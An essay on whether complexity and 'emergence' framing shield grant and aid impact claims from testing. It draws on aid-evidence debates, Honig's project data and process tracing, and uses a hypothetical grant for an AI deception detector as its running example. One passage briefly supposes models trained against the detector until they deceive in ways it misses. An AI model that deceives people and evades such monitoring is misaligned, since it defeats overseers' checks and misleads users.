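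Yudkowsky suggested deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", and asking whether the sentence still fits the same outcomes. "The grant will have an emergent impact" becomes "The grant will have an impact", and the officer can't tell from either version what to look for. This test applies Popper's complaint about Adler to a single word. But Yudkowsky named nobody who used the word this way, and his evidence that the habit is common was that he had lost track of how often he had heard it.

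*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a 2017 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most direct answer. It argues that calling a property emergent predicts that the parts do not have the property at all. If consciousness is emergent, single neurons are not conscious to any degree, and finding a conscious neuron would refute the idea. Similarly, calling an algorithm recursive doesn't tell a programmer how to write it but does narrow the search.

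One commenter replied that this definition also makes weighing over a kilogram an emergent property of the brain, because no neuron weighs that much. Restricting "emergent" to properties of a "different kind" makes the term vague again.

I think the reply shows that the word "emergent" isn't always empty, and it suggests a test for the grant. If the impact is emergent in this sense, the software and the training workshops would change a developer's releases only when combined. The foundation could check that by giving some developers the software, some the workshops and some both. A team that says only "our impact is emergent" hasn't made that prediction. Even in the reply's sense, the word describes how an impact comes about and doesn't establish that there was one.

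In *A better way of thinking about emergence*, Petter Holme (2023) defends the word on different grounds. He argues that emergent phenomena contain feedback loops, which make it hard to say what caused what, so they need a different form of explanation and a word for it. That is a good reason not to force a grant's effects into a single causal chain, but it gives no basis for predicting those effects. In *Emergence*, Holme (2022) called the concept helpful but nothing to mystify. His example was the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism. Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional version exactly, but nobody has solved the three-dimensional one. The example fits Yudkowsky's distinction well because the explanation comes from the model and the mathematics.

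Others say that "emergent" describes processes whose outcomes can be found only by letting them happen. *Setting the demons loose* answers that this property, called computational irreducibility, rules out prediction only at the highest standard of accuracy and precision. The predictions that matter in science and in practice can be more or less accurate and precise. The 20.5% share in the logistic map example illustrates the same point.

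In *Is Emergence Magic?*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one participant complained that Yudkowsky had picked on careless speakers. Another searched for "the power of emergence" and quickly found Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on emergence, calling it "something magical that happens in certain systems". Johnson went on to explain how ant colonies do it, so he may have meant little by "magical", and the first participant replied that anyone who looks for bad examples will find them. But careless speakers are the relevant ones when judging grant applications.

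Yudkowsky replied to his critics in 2009 that many people had told him emergence has a useful meaning, but the meaning was different every time. Thompson and colleagues had the same difficulty when they reviewed 44 studies, which drew on 18 different attributes of complexity. They could not be certain that two researchers who both wrote "emergence" meant the same thing.

### The 2013 debate on aid evidence

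The best-known debate over whether complexity excuses missing evidence took place on Green's blog in January 2013. It was about the "results agenda", the pressure on aid agencies to show measurable results and value for money.

Rosalind Eyben and Chris Roche, who were organizing a conference on the politics of evidence, opened the debate with *The political implications of evidence-based approaches* (2013), which traced the evidence-based agenda from clinical medicine into British social policy after 1997. They objected mainly on political grounds, arguing that treating aid as a technical matter builds an "anti-politics firewall", behind which experts define the problem and poor people become subjects for treatment instead of citizens with a voice. They compared this with talk in the 1930s of Africa as a living laboratory.

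Eyben and Roche brought complexity into the argument by citing Tony Harrison for the view that evidence-based methods apply only to treating individuals. In a wider community, people don't even agree on what the problem is, and Eyben and Roche thought this described most development programs. They also criticized linear projects that "demand omniscience before they have even begun".

Chris Whitty and Stefan Dercon replied the next day in *The evidence debate continues* (2013). Whitty was chief scientific adviser and Dercon chief economist at the Department for International Development (DFID), then the British aid ministry. They accused their opponents of attacking straw men. They agreed that politics and power are central to aid, and said that understanding them takes rigorous evidence too.

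Whitty and Dercon began their discussion of complexity with an anecdote from Whitty's training. The last senior doctors who opposed evidence-based medicine would pat him on the arm and tell him that every patient and every family is different, so nobody can generalize from a mass of data. Those doctors lost the argument. Whitty and Dercon wrote that as evidence replaced expert opinion, the likelihood of dying from a heart attack fell by 40% in ten years.

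Whitty and Dercon then wrote that people can eradicate the cattle disease rinderpest and build bridges over the Zambezi, but know much less about how to reduce violence against women or police corruption. They attributed this to decades of systematic testing in the first two fields and not in the others. They added that health policy has far better evidence than education policy, though both are social and depend on context. They called the gaps a shameful collective failure, and wrote that nobody should excuse them with "the feeble assertion that it is too difficult or complicated". They replied to Harrison's point that researchers had spent more than thirty years developing methods for studying whole communities, such as trials that randomize groups instead of individuals.

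Whitty and Dercon admitted that much of international development, including their own work, had very limited evidence behind it. They said this meant that nobody knew which parts of the work were pointless, not that all of it was.

In *Evidence and results wonkwar final salvo (for now)*, Eyben and Roche (2013) replied on January 24 that social change is "emergent and messy" and that nobody can fully understand the relationships that produce it. They argued that good practitioners therefore attend to process as much as to goals and look for openings. Using the management writer Dave Snowden's terms, they called bridges and rinderpest *complicated* problems and police corruption a *complex* one, because it involves so many people who disagree. They suggested that some of the "evidence-barren" areas might look barren only to readers who ignore sociology and anthropology. They denied opposing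 evidence and called the claim that they did a "wilful mis-stating" of their position. They wanted more evidence, especially on how the results agenda changes aid agencies' behavior, and found it odd that champions of evidence were reluctant to collect it.

Whitty and Dercon chose not to write again. In the blog's poll of about 500 readers, 34% sided with them and 31% with Eyben and Roche. Green thought the two sides had largely talked past each other. One of his commenters complained that current methods fail to grapple with complex systems, and Green agreed that the opening exchange had rather missed this problem.

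### What each side documented

Whitty and Dercon alleged that people use difficulty as an excuse, but they did not document a case in which managers blamed complexity after their program failed. The closest example is their anecdote about senior doctors, but the doctors are unnamed, and they objected to testing in general rather than explaining away a result.

The post's use of the heart attack figure is itself an example of assigning credit after the event. The post does not estimate how much of the fall is due to evidence-based medicine or rule out other causes, such as a decline in smoking. The claim may well be right, since trials of particular treatments could support it, but as worded it would not pass the test that Whitty and Dercon wanted to apply to aid programs.

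They had a stronger case when they denied that complexity makes community programs untestable. The Sierra Leone study, published the year before, had randomized a program meant to change local institutions, and its result went against the hope that those institutions would grow stronger. Harrison's rule is therefore false as a general statement. Eyben and Roche could still argue, more narrowly, that a result from Sierra Leone may not hold in another country. They raised this point in passing when they asked whether evidence from one program can sensibly be used in another.

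Eyben and Roche openly recommended two of the protective moves. They preferred working through relationships to "narrowly defined pre-set projects and outcomes", which leaves open what will count as a success, and they wanted practitioners to learn and adapt as they go. Neither recommendation shows that anyone hid a failure. They also asked agencies to find out how the people they meant to help judged the work. Those people could judge it badly, but Eyben and Roche did not say which verdict should make an agency stop.

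Their claim that the results agenda distorts aid was also an allegation, and they were open about that. They said in the first post that firmer conclusions needed more information, which they were asking practitioners for through their conference. They also suggested sending anthropologists into DFID to watch how its policies on results changed what staff did.

In their exchange over police corruption, Whitty and Dercon explained the lack of solutions by a lack of testing, while Eyben and Roche explained it by the nature of the problem. If Whitty and Dercon were right, some decades of trials should yield methods that reduce corruption in one police force after another, whereas if Eyben and Roche were right, methods that worked in one force would keep failing in the next. Both sides missed a chance to make their explanations testable, because neither said how many such failures or successes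 would change its mind.

Whitty and Dercon stressed that relying on evidence means giving up things that experts agreed should work but that fail when tested. Green found them particularly convincing on this, and concluded that the role of evidence is to show that something does *not* work. He doubted that this was politically possible, having just read Ed Carr's critique of Bill Gates's approach to evaluation, which argued that organizations often hide failure to protect their funding and credibility. If Carr is right, an organization that measures everything has the same motive to hide a failure as one that calls its impact emergent.

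## How linear models produce false precision

Defenders of complexity framing can answer that linear models also shield claims from testing. A team that multiplies five guesses and reports the answer to one decimal place hides its ignorance just as well as one that calls its impact emergent. Lowe makes a brief version of this charge, complaining that funders who insist on a linear chain get invented data. A fuller version adds that staff do worse work when they have to hit the chain's targets, and there is some evidence for that.

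### Five steps and one number

Suppose the program officer models the detector grant as a chain of five steps and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. She knows little about any of them, so she gives each probability only as a range from 0.3 to 0.7. The table shows the chance that the chain reaches each step.

| Step | If every step is 0.3 | If every step is 0.5 | If every step is 0.7 |
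|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The team builds a working detector | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 2. It works on commercial models | 9% | 25% | 49% |
| 3. Two large developers run it before release | 2.7% | 12.5% | 34% |
| 4. They fix or hold back the models it flags | 0.8% | 6.3% | 24% |
| 5. People who use deployed systems meet less deception | 0.2% | 3.1% | 17% |

The bottom row runs from 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, to 0.7⁵, or 17%, which is 69 times as high. If the officer enters 0.5 for every step, her spreadsheet returns 3.125%, and "3.1%" goes into the memo to the board. The board would reasonably assume the true figure was close to that, perhaps 2% or 4%, but her evidence is compatible with anything from 0.24% to 17%.

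The gap matters for the decision. Suppose the foundation values the impact at $50 million, so a $1 million grant is worth making if its chance of success is above 2%. The grant clears that threshold at 3.1%, and easily at 17%, but falls short by a factor of eight at 0.24%.

Both extremes require the officer to be wrong in the same direction on all five steps. If her errors are independent, and each true probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the product falls between about 1% and 6% nine times out of ten, which still includes the 2% line. But someone who is too hopeful about one step may well be too hopeful about the next. If the five probabilities always move together, the product can again vary 69-fold, and its average rises from 3.1% to 4.9%, because the high cases raise it more than the low cases lower it.

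The officer's answer also depends on how many steps she divides the chain into. If she splits each step in two and gives all ten a probability of 0.5, she gets 0.1%. If she merges the chain into three steps at 0.5 each, she gets 12.5%. Smaller steps should have higher probabilities, but if she knows little about them, she may not raise her guesses enough.

The multiplication is still valid. She could report the range instead of the midpoint, which would give the board some information. If no step is more probable than 0.7, the team is far too confident in saying that the work *will* make deployed systems safer, at least by this route.

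### What the chain leaves out

The research could also have an impact if a developer read the team's paper and built its own detector, a government testing body took up the method, or one of the team's engineers joined a developer and changed its practice. If each of these three routes had the same 3.1% chance as the first, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the four works would be 1 − 0.969⁴, or about 12%. An officer who reports 3.1% as the chance of impact is reporting the chance for only one route. The team still can't add routes until the total looks good, because each new route needs its own estimate and some reason to believe it.

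Steps also depend on one another. Suppose the officer asks one expert whether the detector will work on commercial models and another whether two developers will run it, and both say 50%. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both happen. But developers will probably try the software first. If they are 90% likely to run a detector that works and 10% likely to run one that doesn't, the overall chance that they run it is still 50%, but the chance that it works and they run it is 45%. Using 45% instead of 25% raises the final estimate from 3.1% to 5.6%. Dependence can also lower the estimate. The developers most willing to run the detector may be the careful ones, whose models deceive people least, so there would be less for step 5 to improve.

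A linear chain can't represent feedback. Once developers use the detector, they may train their models until it stops flagging them, and some of those models may have learned to deceive in ways it misses. If the detector catches 80% of deception at first and each round of such training cuts that share by a quarter, it catches about 25% after four rounds. The chain also omits harms, such as a developer trusting the detector and dropping a better check.

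### When a measurable step becomes the target

A foundation can count papers and downloads, but it can hardly count the deceptions that users never encountered. Hayek described the usual result in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). He argued that physicists measure what a theory identifies as important, while people in the social sciences often treat whatever they can measure as important and act as if nothing else mattered.

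Hayek's example was unemployment. Economists had figures showing that employment rose and fell with total demand for goods, so they treated total demand as the cause and urged governments to raise it. Hayek thought the main cause was a mismatch between the goods people wanted and the industries workers were in, kept in place by distorted prices and wages. Nobody could supply figures for this, because nobody knew which wages would remove the mismatch. He said he preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to a pretense of exact knowledge that was probably false.

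The example is only as strong as Hayek's theory of unemployment, which he said most economists disregarded. His remarks on testing the theory are more useful here. He called it empirical because it could turn out false, for instance if wages rose generally while the money supply stayed constant and unemployment did not follow. He said what would count against his theory without using numbers, so citing him does little to support a team that will not say what would count against its impact claims.

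Andrew Natsios, who once ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID), made the same complaint about American aid. In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010), he called the officials who handle budgets, compliance and oversight the "counter-bureaucracy". According to Devpolicy Blog's *USAID* (2010), he described reporting rules that crowd out finding and designing projects and push staff toward short-term results, a condition he called "obsessive measurement disorder". In the Hudson Institute's published summary, Natsios states a central principle of development theory: the most precisely measurable programs are the least transformational, and the most transformational are the least measurable.

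Natsios had seen the system from the top, so he is a good source on how much reporting it required, but he is less neutral on whether the reporting was worth it. His principle that the most transformational programs are the least measurable is too strong. The eradication of rinderpest, which came up in the 2013 aid debate, was transformational, and its results could be measured by counting cattle. The principle is also hard to test, because it is hard to see how anyone established that the least measurable programs transformed anything.

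A narrower version, that a measurement becomes less informative once money depends on it, holds up better. If two large developers ran the detector, the officer's confidence would rise from 20% to 56%. But if the foundation makes the next grant depend on that result, the team can ask two developers, as a favor, to run the detector once on an old model. If that makes the team 90% likely to reach the target when the claim is right and 70% likely when the work made no difference, the likelihood ratio drops from 5 to about 1.3. Reaching the target then raises her confidence only from 20% to 24%, though the final report looks the same.

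### Tight control and the results of 9,312 aid projects

Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, tested a related claim on 9,312 projects that nine aid agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. He argued that agencies have to show results when their political overseers distrust them, so their managers control field staff through targets and reports. This control can help by limiting corruption and bad judgment, and it suits work that should be done the same way every time. But staff also start working to meet the targets, and they stop gathering knowledge that they have no freedom to use.

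To illustrate the lost knowledge, Honig describes a job-skills project run with a country's youth ministry. A good field officer senses that the minister is about to lose his post and quietly brings more career civil servants onto the project's steering committee, so that the project will continue after he leaves. The officer could not prove this hunch to headquarters and could not act on it under a fixed plan.

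Such knowledge should matter most where conditions change quickly. Honig therefore predicted a pattern that the data could have contradicted, in which all agencies would do worse in unstable countries, with a larger drop for tightly controlled ones.

He used each project's overall success rating on a six-point scale and an index of state fragility for each country and year. For each agency he built a single autonomy score between 0 and 1, taken from international surveys of how donors behave, including how predictably they pay. A higher score means a more secure agency that hands over more control. In his basic model, the change in a project's rating for each extra point of fragility is

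−0.170 + 0.205 × autonomy

Autonomy in the sample ranged from 0.56 to 0.80. Honig compared a country like Armenia (fragility score 7) with one like Nigeria (17). The first row below shows the result, and the second repeats the calculation using his estimates from a version of the model that also accounts for lasting differences between countries and between sectors.

| Predicted fall in rating, from fragility 7 to 17 | Least autonomous agency | Most autonomous agency |
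|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.55 points | 0.06 points |
| Allowing for country and sector | 0.27 points | 0.01 points |

The pattern still appears in the stricter version, but the gap between the two agencies is half as large and meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. The basic model accounts for about a tenth of the variation in ratings, so it leaves out most of what made projects succeed or fail.

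The agencies or their evaluators assigned the ratings. Honig compared each agency only with itself to account for generous raters, so he can't say that one agency outperformed another in the same country. The result would still mislead if autonomous agencies became more generous than others as conditions got worse, but it held when he accounted for who did the rating. He also checked whether autonomous agencies chose easier places to work and found no sign of it. A bigger weakness is the sample of only nine agencies, which were chosen because they had ratings and would release them. None is among the ten least autonomous of the 33 agencies whose autonomy he could calculate.

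USAID, which ranked 30th of the 33, is therefore missing from the statistics. Honig covered it with case studies instead. One compares two projects in South Africa that aimed to improve how municipalities ran their finances and services. USAID's contractors held training sessions and reported how many people attended. The UK's Department for International Development, which ranked second, paid for advisers who worked inside municipalities for two or three years and largely set their own goals. Honig found little evidence that the training worked. Staff and beneficiaries of the British project reported some real changes in practice, though Honig did not call it an overwhelming success. The head of USAID's project near its end said the indicators were "easier to count" but "didn't tell about the impact".

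The two projects also differed in what they delivered, and a resident adviser might do more good than a day's training under any reporting system. Honig argues that the reporting system shaped the choice of what to deliver, because USAID could verify and report attendance.

His findings concern control, and an agency can draw a linear model without tying funding to it. He also wrote in *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance*, a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, that tighter control goes with better outcomes in tasks such as building roads and delivering medicine, so he did not conclude that targets are bad. For the detector grant, this would mean setting a firm deadline for the software and giving the team much more freedom in how it wins over developers.

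### The 2014 dispute over emergent strategy

The dispute over linear planning reached American foundations in 2014, when the Stanford Social Innovation Review published *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World* by the consultants John Kania, Mark Kramer and Patty Russell. Strategic philanthropy means setting clear goals, planning from data and evaluating the results. Kramer had promoted it in a 1999 article with Michael Porter, so he was partly criticizing his own earlier position. The three had helped hundreds of funders and nonprofits adopt the approach and had often been disappointed.

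They argued that strategic philanthropy assumes a linear chain of causes that funders can predict, attribute and repeat. They thought this worked for problems such as building a hospital or developing a vaccine, and said most philanthropic money goes to problems of that sort. But they thought it failed for complex problems such as population health, where diet, income, family and medical care all affect one another. For these they recommended "emergent strategy", an idea from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg. A funder keeps a clear goal but gives up predicting specific outcomes. It plans jointly with other organizations, looks for momentum it can strengthen, and moves money as conditions change.

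Their main example was the Rockefeller Foundation's $42 million program to promote impact investing, or investing for social benefit as well as profit. The foundation began the program in 2008 without a formal theory of change. Over the next four years, impact investing attracted $6 billion of new capital. Kania, Kramer and Russell wrote that three-quarters of the growth "could be tied directly" to Rockefeller's efforts, a return of about a hundred to one.

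This is a very precise attribution for an article that argues against linear attribution. The article does not estimate how much of the $4.5 billion would have arrived anyway, and its other two examples have the same weakness. It credits a network of mayors supported by Michael Bloomberg's foundation with putting cities on track to cut carbon emissions by 1.3 billion tons a year by 2030, on an annual budget of $9 million. It also links a Canadian foundation's support for a sports network to some $3 billion of spending on sports facilities. All three examples are successes picked after the event, and the article includes no emergent strategy that failed.

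In a response printed by the journal, Katherine Fulton of the Monitor Institute, a consultancy, pointed out that Rockefeller did have a strategy, with strong hypotheses based on research, and lacked only a very precise plan. The article supports her point, reporting that Rockefeller and its partners agreed on four desired outcomes at the start and kept them throughout. The spending did change. About 70% went to leading intermediaries, such as the investor Acumen, in the first two years, and 75% went to research, advocacy and shared platforms in the last three. The case shows that a funder can change its means while keeping its goals fixed, but not that it can do without prediction.

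Peter Frumkin of the University of Pennsylvania said the article attacked a straw man, an isolated planner who follows causal models whatever happens. He thought the hardest problem, which the article missed, was that most of what decides a result lies outside any funder's control. A school's results may depend less on better teaching than on parents' working hours or the local economy. No funder can pay for everything, so it will leave out something important however adaptive it is. He wrote that emergent strategy offers "a bit too much false hope".

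The straw-man charge is only partly fair. The funder of the UK research hubs described below asked for a simple chain, and the hubs' managers felt bound by it, so rigid planning does exist. But neither Kania and colleagues nor Frumkin offered evidence of how common rigid planning was among foundations.

Mark Speich of the Vodafone Foundation, a critic of the emergent camp, accepted its description of complexity but thought its remedy "falls somewhat short of being strategic". He called it adaptive tactics, since prudent managers adjust programs to events every day. He also reported that some European funders, after finding they couldn't isolate the effect of one program, had resorted to simulating impact assessment with inadequate methods, which is a form of false precision.

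Another respondent, who had worked in international development, said critics had long complained that the logframe did not represent a complex world. It was still the standard tool, the respondent argued, because models are supposed to simplify and the elaborate alternatives were even harder to use for planning and measurement. In a country where donors, charities and ministries all work on health, getting them to agree on a short list of indicators is an achievement, and the respondent could not imagine bringing a systems map to those discussions. This is a good argument that logframes are useful for coordination, but a weaker one that they are accurate, since a tool can also survive because funders require it.

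Paul Brest of Stanford University thought that problems lie on a continuum from simple to complex, and that all of them require planning and prediction. A campaigner who lobbies one senator because others follow his lead is making a causal prediction, however chaotic the politics. Brest also worried that treating some problems as a separate, complex category would reduce the pressure on funders to adapt their plans for the rest.

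Zia Khan, a vice president at the Rockefeller Foundation, agreed with much of the article but defended specific predictions. He described the foundation's campaign against hookworm in the American South, which began in 1909 with a clear goal and three strategies, then improvised when southerners resented the suggestion that they were infected. He argued that a funder that starts with a specific hypothesis can tell what it has learned by departing from it. His most important question for testability was how anyone can tell whether complexity or poor implementation is to blame when a program misses its goals.

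In their reply, Kania, Kramer and Russell quoted Khan's question and called the underlying tension a central challenge for the field, but did not answer the question. They did restate the case against linear models well, writing that foundations had fallen into an "accountability trap" by confusing the real need to track progress with a wish for false precision in plans and results.

### What twelve research hubs drew

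There is some evidence on the respondent's claim that complex alternatives are too hard to use in practice. In *Theory of Change in Complex Research for Development Programmes*, Chapman, Boodhoo and colleagues (2023) studied twelve research hubs that UK Research and Innovation, a British government agency, funded to work on problems such as health, gender equality and biodiversity in poorer countries. The hubs had a planned budget of £200 million and involved up to 400 partner organizations in 85 countries.

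The funder wanted a draft theory of change with each proposal and a full one within six months. Its first, two-page guidance suggested a simple chain from inputs to impact. Chapman and colleagues collected documents from all twelve hubs and interviewed thirteen people responsible for evaluation at ten of them.

Only one of the ten hubs used systems mapping, in which staff and partners draw connections and feedback loops with special software. It was useful there, but the hub had to hire someone to help run it. Other hubs tried nested theories of change, with a general diagram for the hub and separate ones for countries or themes. Several interviewees liked the idea, but one called the attempt a "disaster" for lack of time and money, and another called it a waste of time.

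Many hubs simplified their models on purpose. One interviewee said that the hub's original, messy diagram worked better, but that later versions became more linear because the funder found a streamlined document easier. Other hubs left out feedback loops. Another interviewee defended the linear diagram as a picture of what the hub intended, not of how the world worked. That is a reasonable use of a linear model, but it becomes misleading when a funder reads the intention as a forecast.

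Some funders treated a hub's early plans as binding, or the hubs feared they would. At one hub, researchers were worried about committing themselves, so the manager got written confirmation from the funder that the hub could revise its theory of change every year and would not be held to the first version. The same manager said people had put down obvious, achievable ambitions instead of what they really wanted to do. One hub refused to produce a logframe, arguing that change is not linear.

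Chapman and colleagues conclude that when time and money are limited, a simple chain may serve better than a complex diagram that nobody finishes. All ten hubs reported some benefit from having a theory of change, often as a common language between disciplines. But the study shows which diagrams people found usable, and does not compare how well the diagrams predicted events. It covers only about the program's first two and a half years, before the funder cut the budget in 2021. Three of the researchers were also evaluators for one of the hubs, though they tried to limit the effect of this, for example by having several people code the interviews.

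### Can a linear model fail?

NPC, a British consultancy that helps charities measure their impact, responded to the complaint about linearity in *Theory of Change* (2025). It says that a theory of change can be messy and need not be linear, and that people often oversimplify when they reduce their thinking to a diagram for others to read. For complicated cases, it recommends combining a theory of change with systems mapping. NPC sells help with theories of change, so it has an interest in defending them. The hubs' experience fits NPC's account of where the simplifying happens, but it also suggests that the messy version takes more resources than many organizations have.

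NPC accepts the criticism that change doesn't happen as the diagram shows, and replies that a theory of change should be a living document. That is good advice for a team that wants to learn, but it also lets a team avoid refutation. If the detector team redraws its chain after every disappointment, the current version will always match the facts. The foundation can easily prevent this by keeping the dated originals.

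Linear models also offer other ways to avoid refutation. A team can blame a missed step on one of its listed assumptions, as Duhem's point allows. It can report on steps 1 and 2 and never check step 5. It can also excuse a failure by citing a low predicted chance of success. If the officer's chain gives the grant a 3.1% chance, she expected it to fail. A failure also does little to distinguish between the two ends of her range, because it is only 1.2 times as probable if the true chance of success is 0.24% as it is if the true chance is 17%.

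If no improvement appears and each step depends on the one before it, the chain gives her somewhere to look. She can start by checking step 3. If two developers did run the detector, a later step failed, and if they did not, the failure was at step 3 or earlier. She can find it in at most three checks. If the team had said only that its impact would emerge from many interacting influences, she would have no reason to start in one place rather than another.

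This partly answers Khan. An unfinished detector suggests poor implementation, and one that fails on commercial models suggests a wrong theory. If it worked everywhere and developers still ignored it, the cause might be its cost, their secrecy or a rival product, and she would have to ask them. Duhem's difficulty remains within each step, but fewer assumptions could be at fault.

Checking also reduces the false precision, because evidence replaces guesses. Once we know that steps 1 and 2 have happened, only three steps are uncertain, and the chance of impact lies between 2.7% and 34%, a 13-fold range instead of a 69-fold one.

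The method can miss impact that occurs outside the forecast chain. If one of the team's engineers joined a developer and improved its models without using the software, the officer would find a break at step 3 and record a failure. So she should also look for successes outside the five rows, but give them less credit because they weren't forecast.

She also has to be free to act on a break when she finds one. In South Africa, the trainers held their sessions and the attendance figures were accurate. The break came at the next step, when officials told the trainers they had other priorities. One person who worked on the project told Honig that the team could tell the training was failing, but that the targets kept them from changing course.

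## Stating a complexity-based claim so that it can fail

The foundation and the detector team could agree in advance on what would count for and against the claim, and leave the team free to change how it works. The South African trainers could see that their targets were wrong but had no freedom to change them. The detector team could also avoid that problem by promising nothing in particular, but then the program officer would learn nothing from the results.

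Two methods help evaluators with this without requiring a linear plan. In *contribution analysis*, they build a case that a program was one of the causes of a change. In *process tracing*, which comes from the study of historical events, they search a single case for evidence they would expect if one explanation were true but not if its rivals were.

### Contribution analysis

Evaluators often can't set up a counterfactual, for example because a program already covers the whole population. John Mayne developed contribution analysis for such cases. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, set out its six steps:

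1. State the question about causes, and how confident the answer has to be.
2. Draw a theory of change, with its assumptions, its risks and the other things that might have influenced the result.
3. Collect the evidence that already exists.
4. Write the "contribution story" so far and look for its weak links.
5. Collect new evidence on the weak links.
6. Revise the story, and return to step 5 if it is still weak.

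The evaluator may claim a contribution if the theory of change was plausible, the program carried out its planned activities, the expected results occurred and the assumptions held, and the evaluator has examined other influences and accounted for their contributions.

The theory of change can contain feedback loops, and the program need not have acted alone. Mayne's claim is that a package of causes was enough to bring about the change and would not have worked without the program. This is more definite than "we contributed", because it is false if the other causes would have been enough on their own.

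Befani and Mayne illustrate this with an invented program that trains teachers to take girls' education seriously. Girls' test scores rise, but a garment factory that employed many of the girls has also closed. One part of the new teaching works only because the closure gave the girls free afternoons to study, so the closure and the training belong to the same causal package. A visit by a famous activist might have raised the scores independently of that package.

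In the detector example, a new law on AI could be either a joint cause or a rival explanation. It is a joint cause if it made a developer want a check for deception and the team's paper showed the developer how to build one, in which case the team can claim a contribution. It is a rival explanation if it would have led the developer to an equally good check without the paper.

An evaluator who follows the six steps knows which links to check, but not what evidence would show whether they hold. Befani and Mayne add process tracing to identify that evidence.

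### Naming the rivals before looking

Oxfam was an early user of process tracing in aid work. In January 2013, it carried out an *Effectiveness Review* of a campaign for free health care in Ghana using this method. Barbara Befani and others then added explicit probabilities to it. In *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, a guide for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies, Befani (2021) starts with the wording of the claim. She rejects "the programme had benefits" as too vague, since even a disastrous program has probably helped at least one person.

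Suppose a large developer starts to check its models for deception before release, and the team reports that it "contributed". The officer asks for something that could be false, and they settle on "The developer based its check on the method in our paper." She thinks this is 30% likely. (Her 20% was for the larger claim that the work makes deployed systems safer.)

She then lists the rival explanations, in which the paper made no difference, and considers what she would find under each. If the team is right, the developer's engineers may have cited the paper in a design document dated before the developer adopted the check. She puts the chance of finding such a document at 0.4, because engineers often don't cite their sources. She might still find one if a rival explanation is right, since an engineer may cite a paper without using it.

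| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of finding the document | Probability if she finds it | Probability if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer used the team's method | 30% | 0.40 | 77% | 21% |
| Its own engineers devised the check | 35% | 0.04 | 9% | 40% |
| It used another laboratory's method | 20% | 0.09 | 12% | 22% |
| It bought a standard check to satisfy a new law | 15% | 0.02 | 2% | 17% |

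Weighted by how likely each one is, the three rivals together imply a 0.05 chance of finding the document. The likelihood ratio for finding it is 0.4/0.05, or 8, which raises the odds of the team's claim from 0.43 to 3.4, a probability of 77%. If she doesn't find it, the ratio is 0.6/0.95, or 0.63, and the probability falls only to 21%, because she had just a 0.4 chance of finding the document even if the claim was true.

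She could also ask the developer's staff whether the team's work influenced them. Befani and Mayne explain that praise from people with a stake is weak evidence because they would probably give it whatever had happened. The staff may want to be polite, or to show that their company listens to outside researchers. The officer puts the chance of a "yes" at 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is not.

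| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Her 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A design document cites the paper | 0.40 | 0.05 | 77% |
| She finds no such document | 0.60 | 0.95 | 21% |
| Staff say the work influenced them | 0.90 | 0.70 | 36% |
| Staff say it did not | 0.10 | 0.30 | 13% |

If the staff say the research influenced them, the probability that it did would barely change, but if they say it didn't, the probability would fall by more than half. The interview is worth doing mainly because the staff might deny any influence, and a final report that quotes only the favorable answers leaves out that possibility.

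She has to write these numbers down before she asks for anything. Once she has a document that cites the paper, she will find it easy to believe that such documents are rare, especially if she recommended the grant.

The officer also gains something by calculating instead of judging the evidence by feel. Befani describes an experiment with two bags of 1,000 balls, one with 700 red and 300 blue, the other with the colors reversed. People picked a bag without knowing which it was and drew twelve balls, returning each one before drawing the next. Those who drew eight red and four blue put the chance that they had the mostly red bag at about 70%, but the correct answer is 97%. Befani calls this error conservatism and says the formula eliminates it. The formula does correct the arithmetic, but people in the experiment had been told what was in the bags, while the officer doesn't know how often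 engineers cite papers they didn't use.

Evaluators went through the same steps for a real campaign in Uganda. The country's wildlife authority had raised the amount local communities receive from each gorilla-tourism permit from $5 to $10. A conservation network led by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organization, claimed to have influenced the decision. One rival explanation was that the authority had relied on someone else's research, and another was that its board had already been considering the change. The network's chairman had written a letter asking for exactly this increase, which Befani rates as almost a smoking gun. But the letter proves only that the network asked, and the board might have decided before reading it. To test that possibility, the evaluators needed the board's papers from before the lobbying began.

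### Adding up several pieces of evidence

The officer can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose she interviews ten people at the developer and all ten say that the team's work influenced them. Each answer has a ratio of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and multiplying all ten gives about 12. That would raise the claim's probability from 30% to 84%, higher than the design document raised it. But if the ten are colleagues who tell one another the same story, the last nine answers add almost nothing, and the probability should stay near 36%.

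Befani notes that pieces of evidence can be independent of each other if the claim is true but not if it is false. Staff with something to hide have more reason to agree on a story than staff who are just recalling what happened. She suggests asking whether the evidence already found has changed the chance of seeing each new item, and discounting the item if it has. The officer would do better to look for a different kind of evidence, such as code that reproduces an odd feature of the team's software, than to book an eleventh interview.

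### What else to fix in advance

A team can meet these standards and still avoid failure by never setting a date. The date should depend on when the effect ought to appear. Moore, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *From complex social interventions to interventions in complex social systems*, recommend thinking through the likely outcomes over time before deciding how long to follow a program. They describe how a hospital with settled routines can push out a new surgical practice and return to its old ways. The detector team might therefore name two dates, predicting that a developer will be running the check by the end of 2028 and will still be running it at the end of 2030. If the developer has dropped the check by the second date, the claim to a lasting change has failed.

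The team can fix the outcome and leave the method open. Moore and colleagues suggest judging whether a program performs the same function in each place, whatever form it takes there. The team could promise, for example, that developers will catch deception before release, whether they use its software, write their own version or hire someone the team trained. The program can then adapt to each setting without an open-ended list of outcomes that count as success. Moore and colleagues also argue that accepting complexity doesn't require a complex evaluation, and that evaluating a whole system may be neither possible nor necessary.

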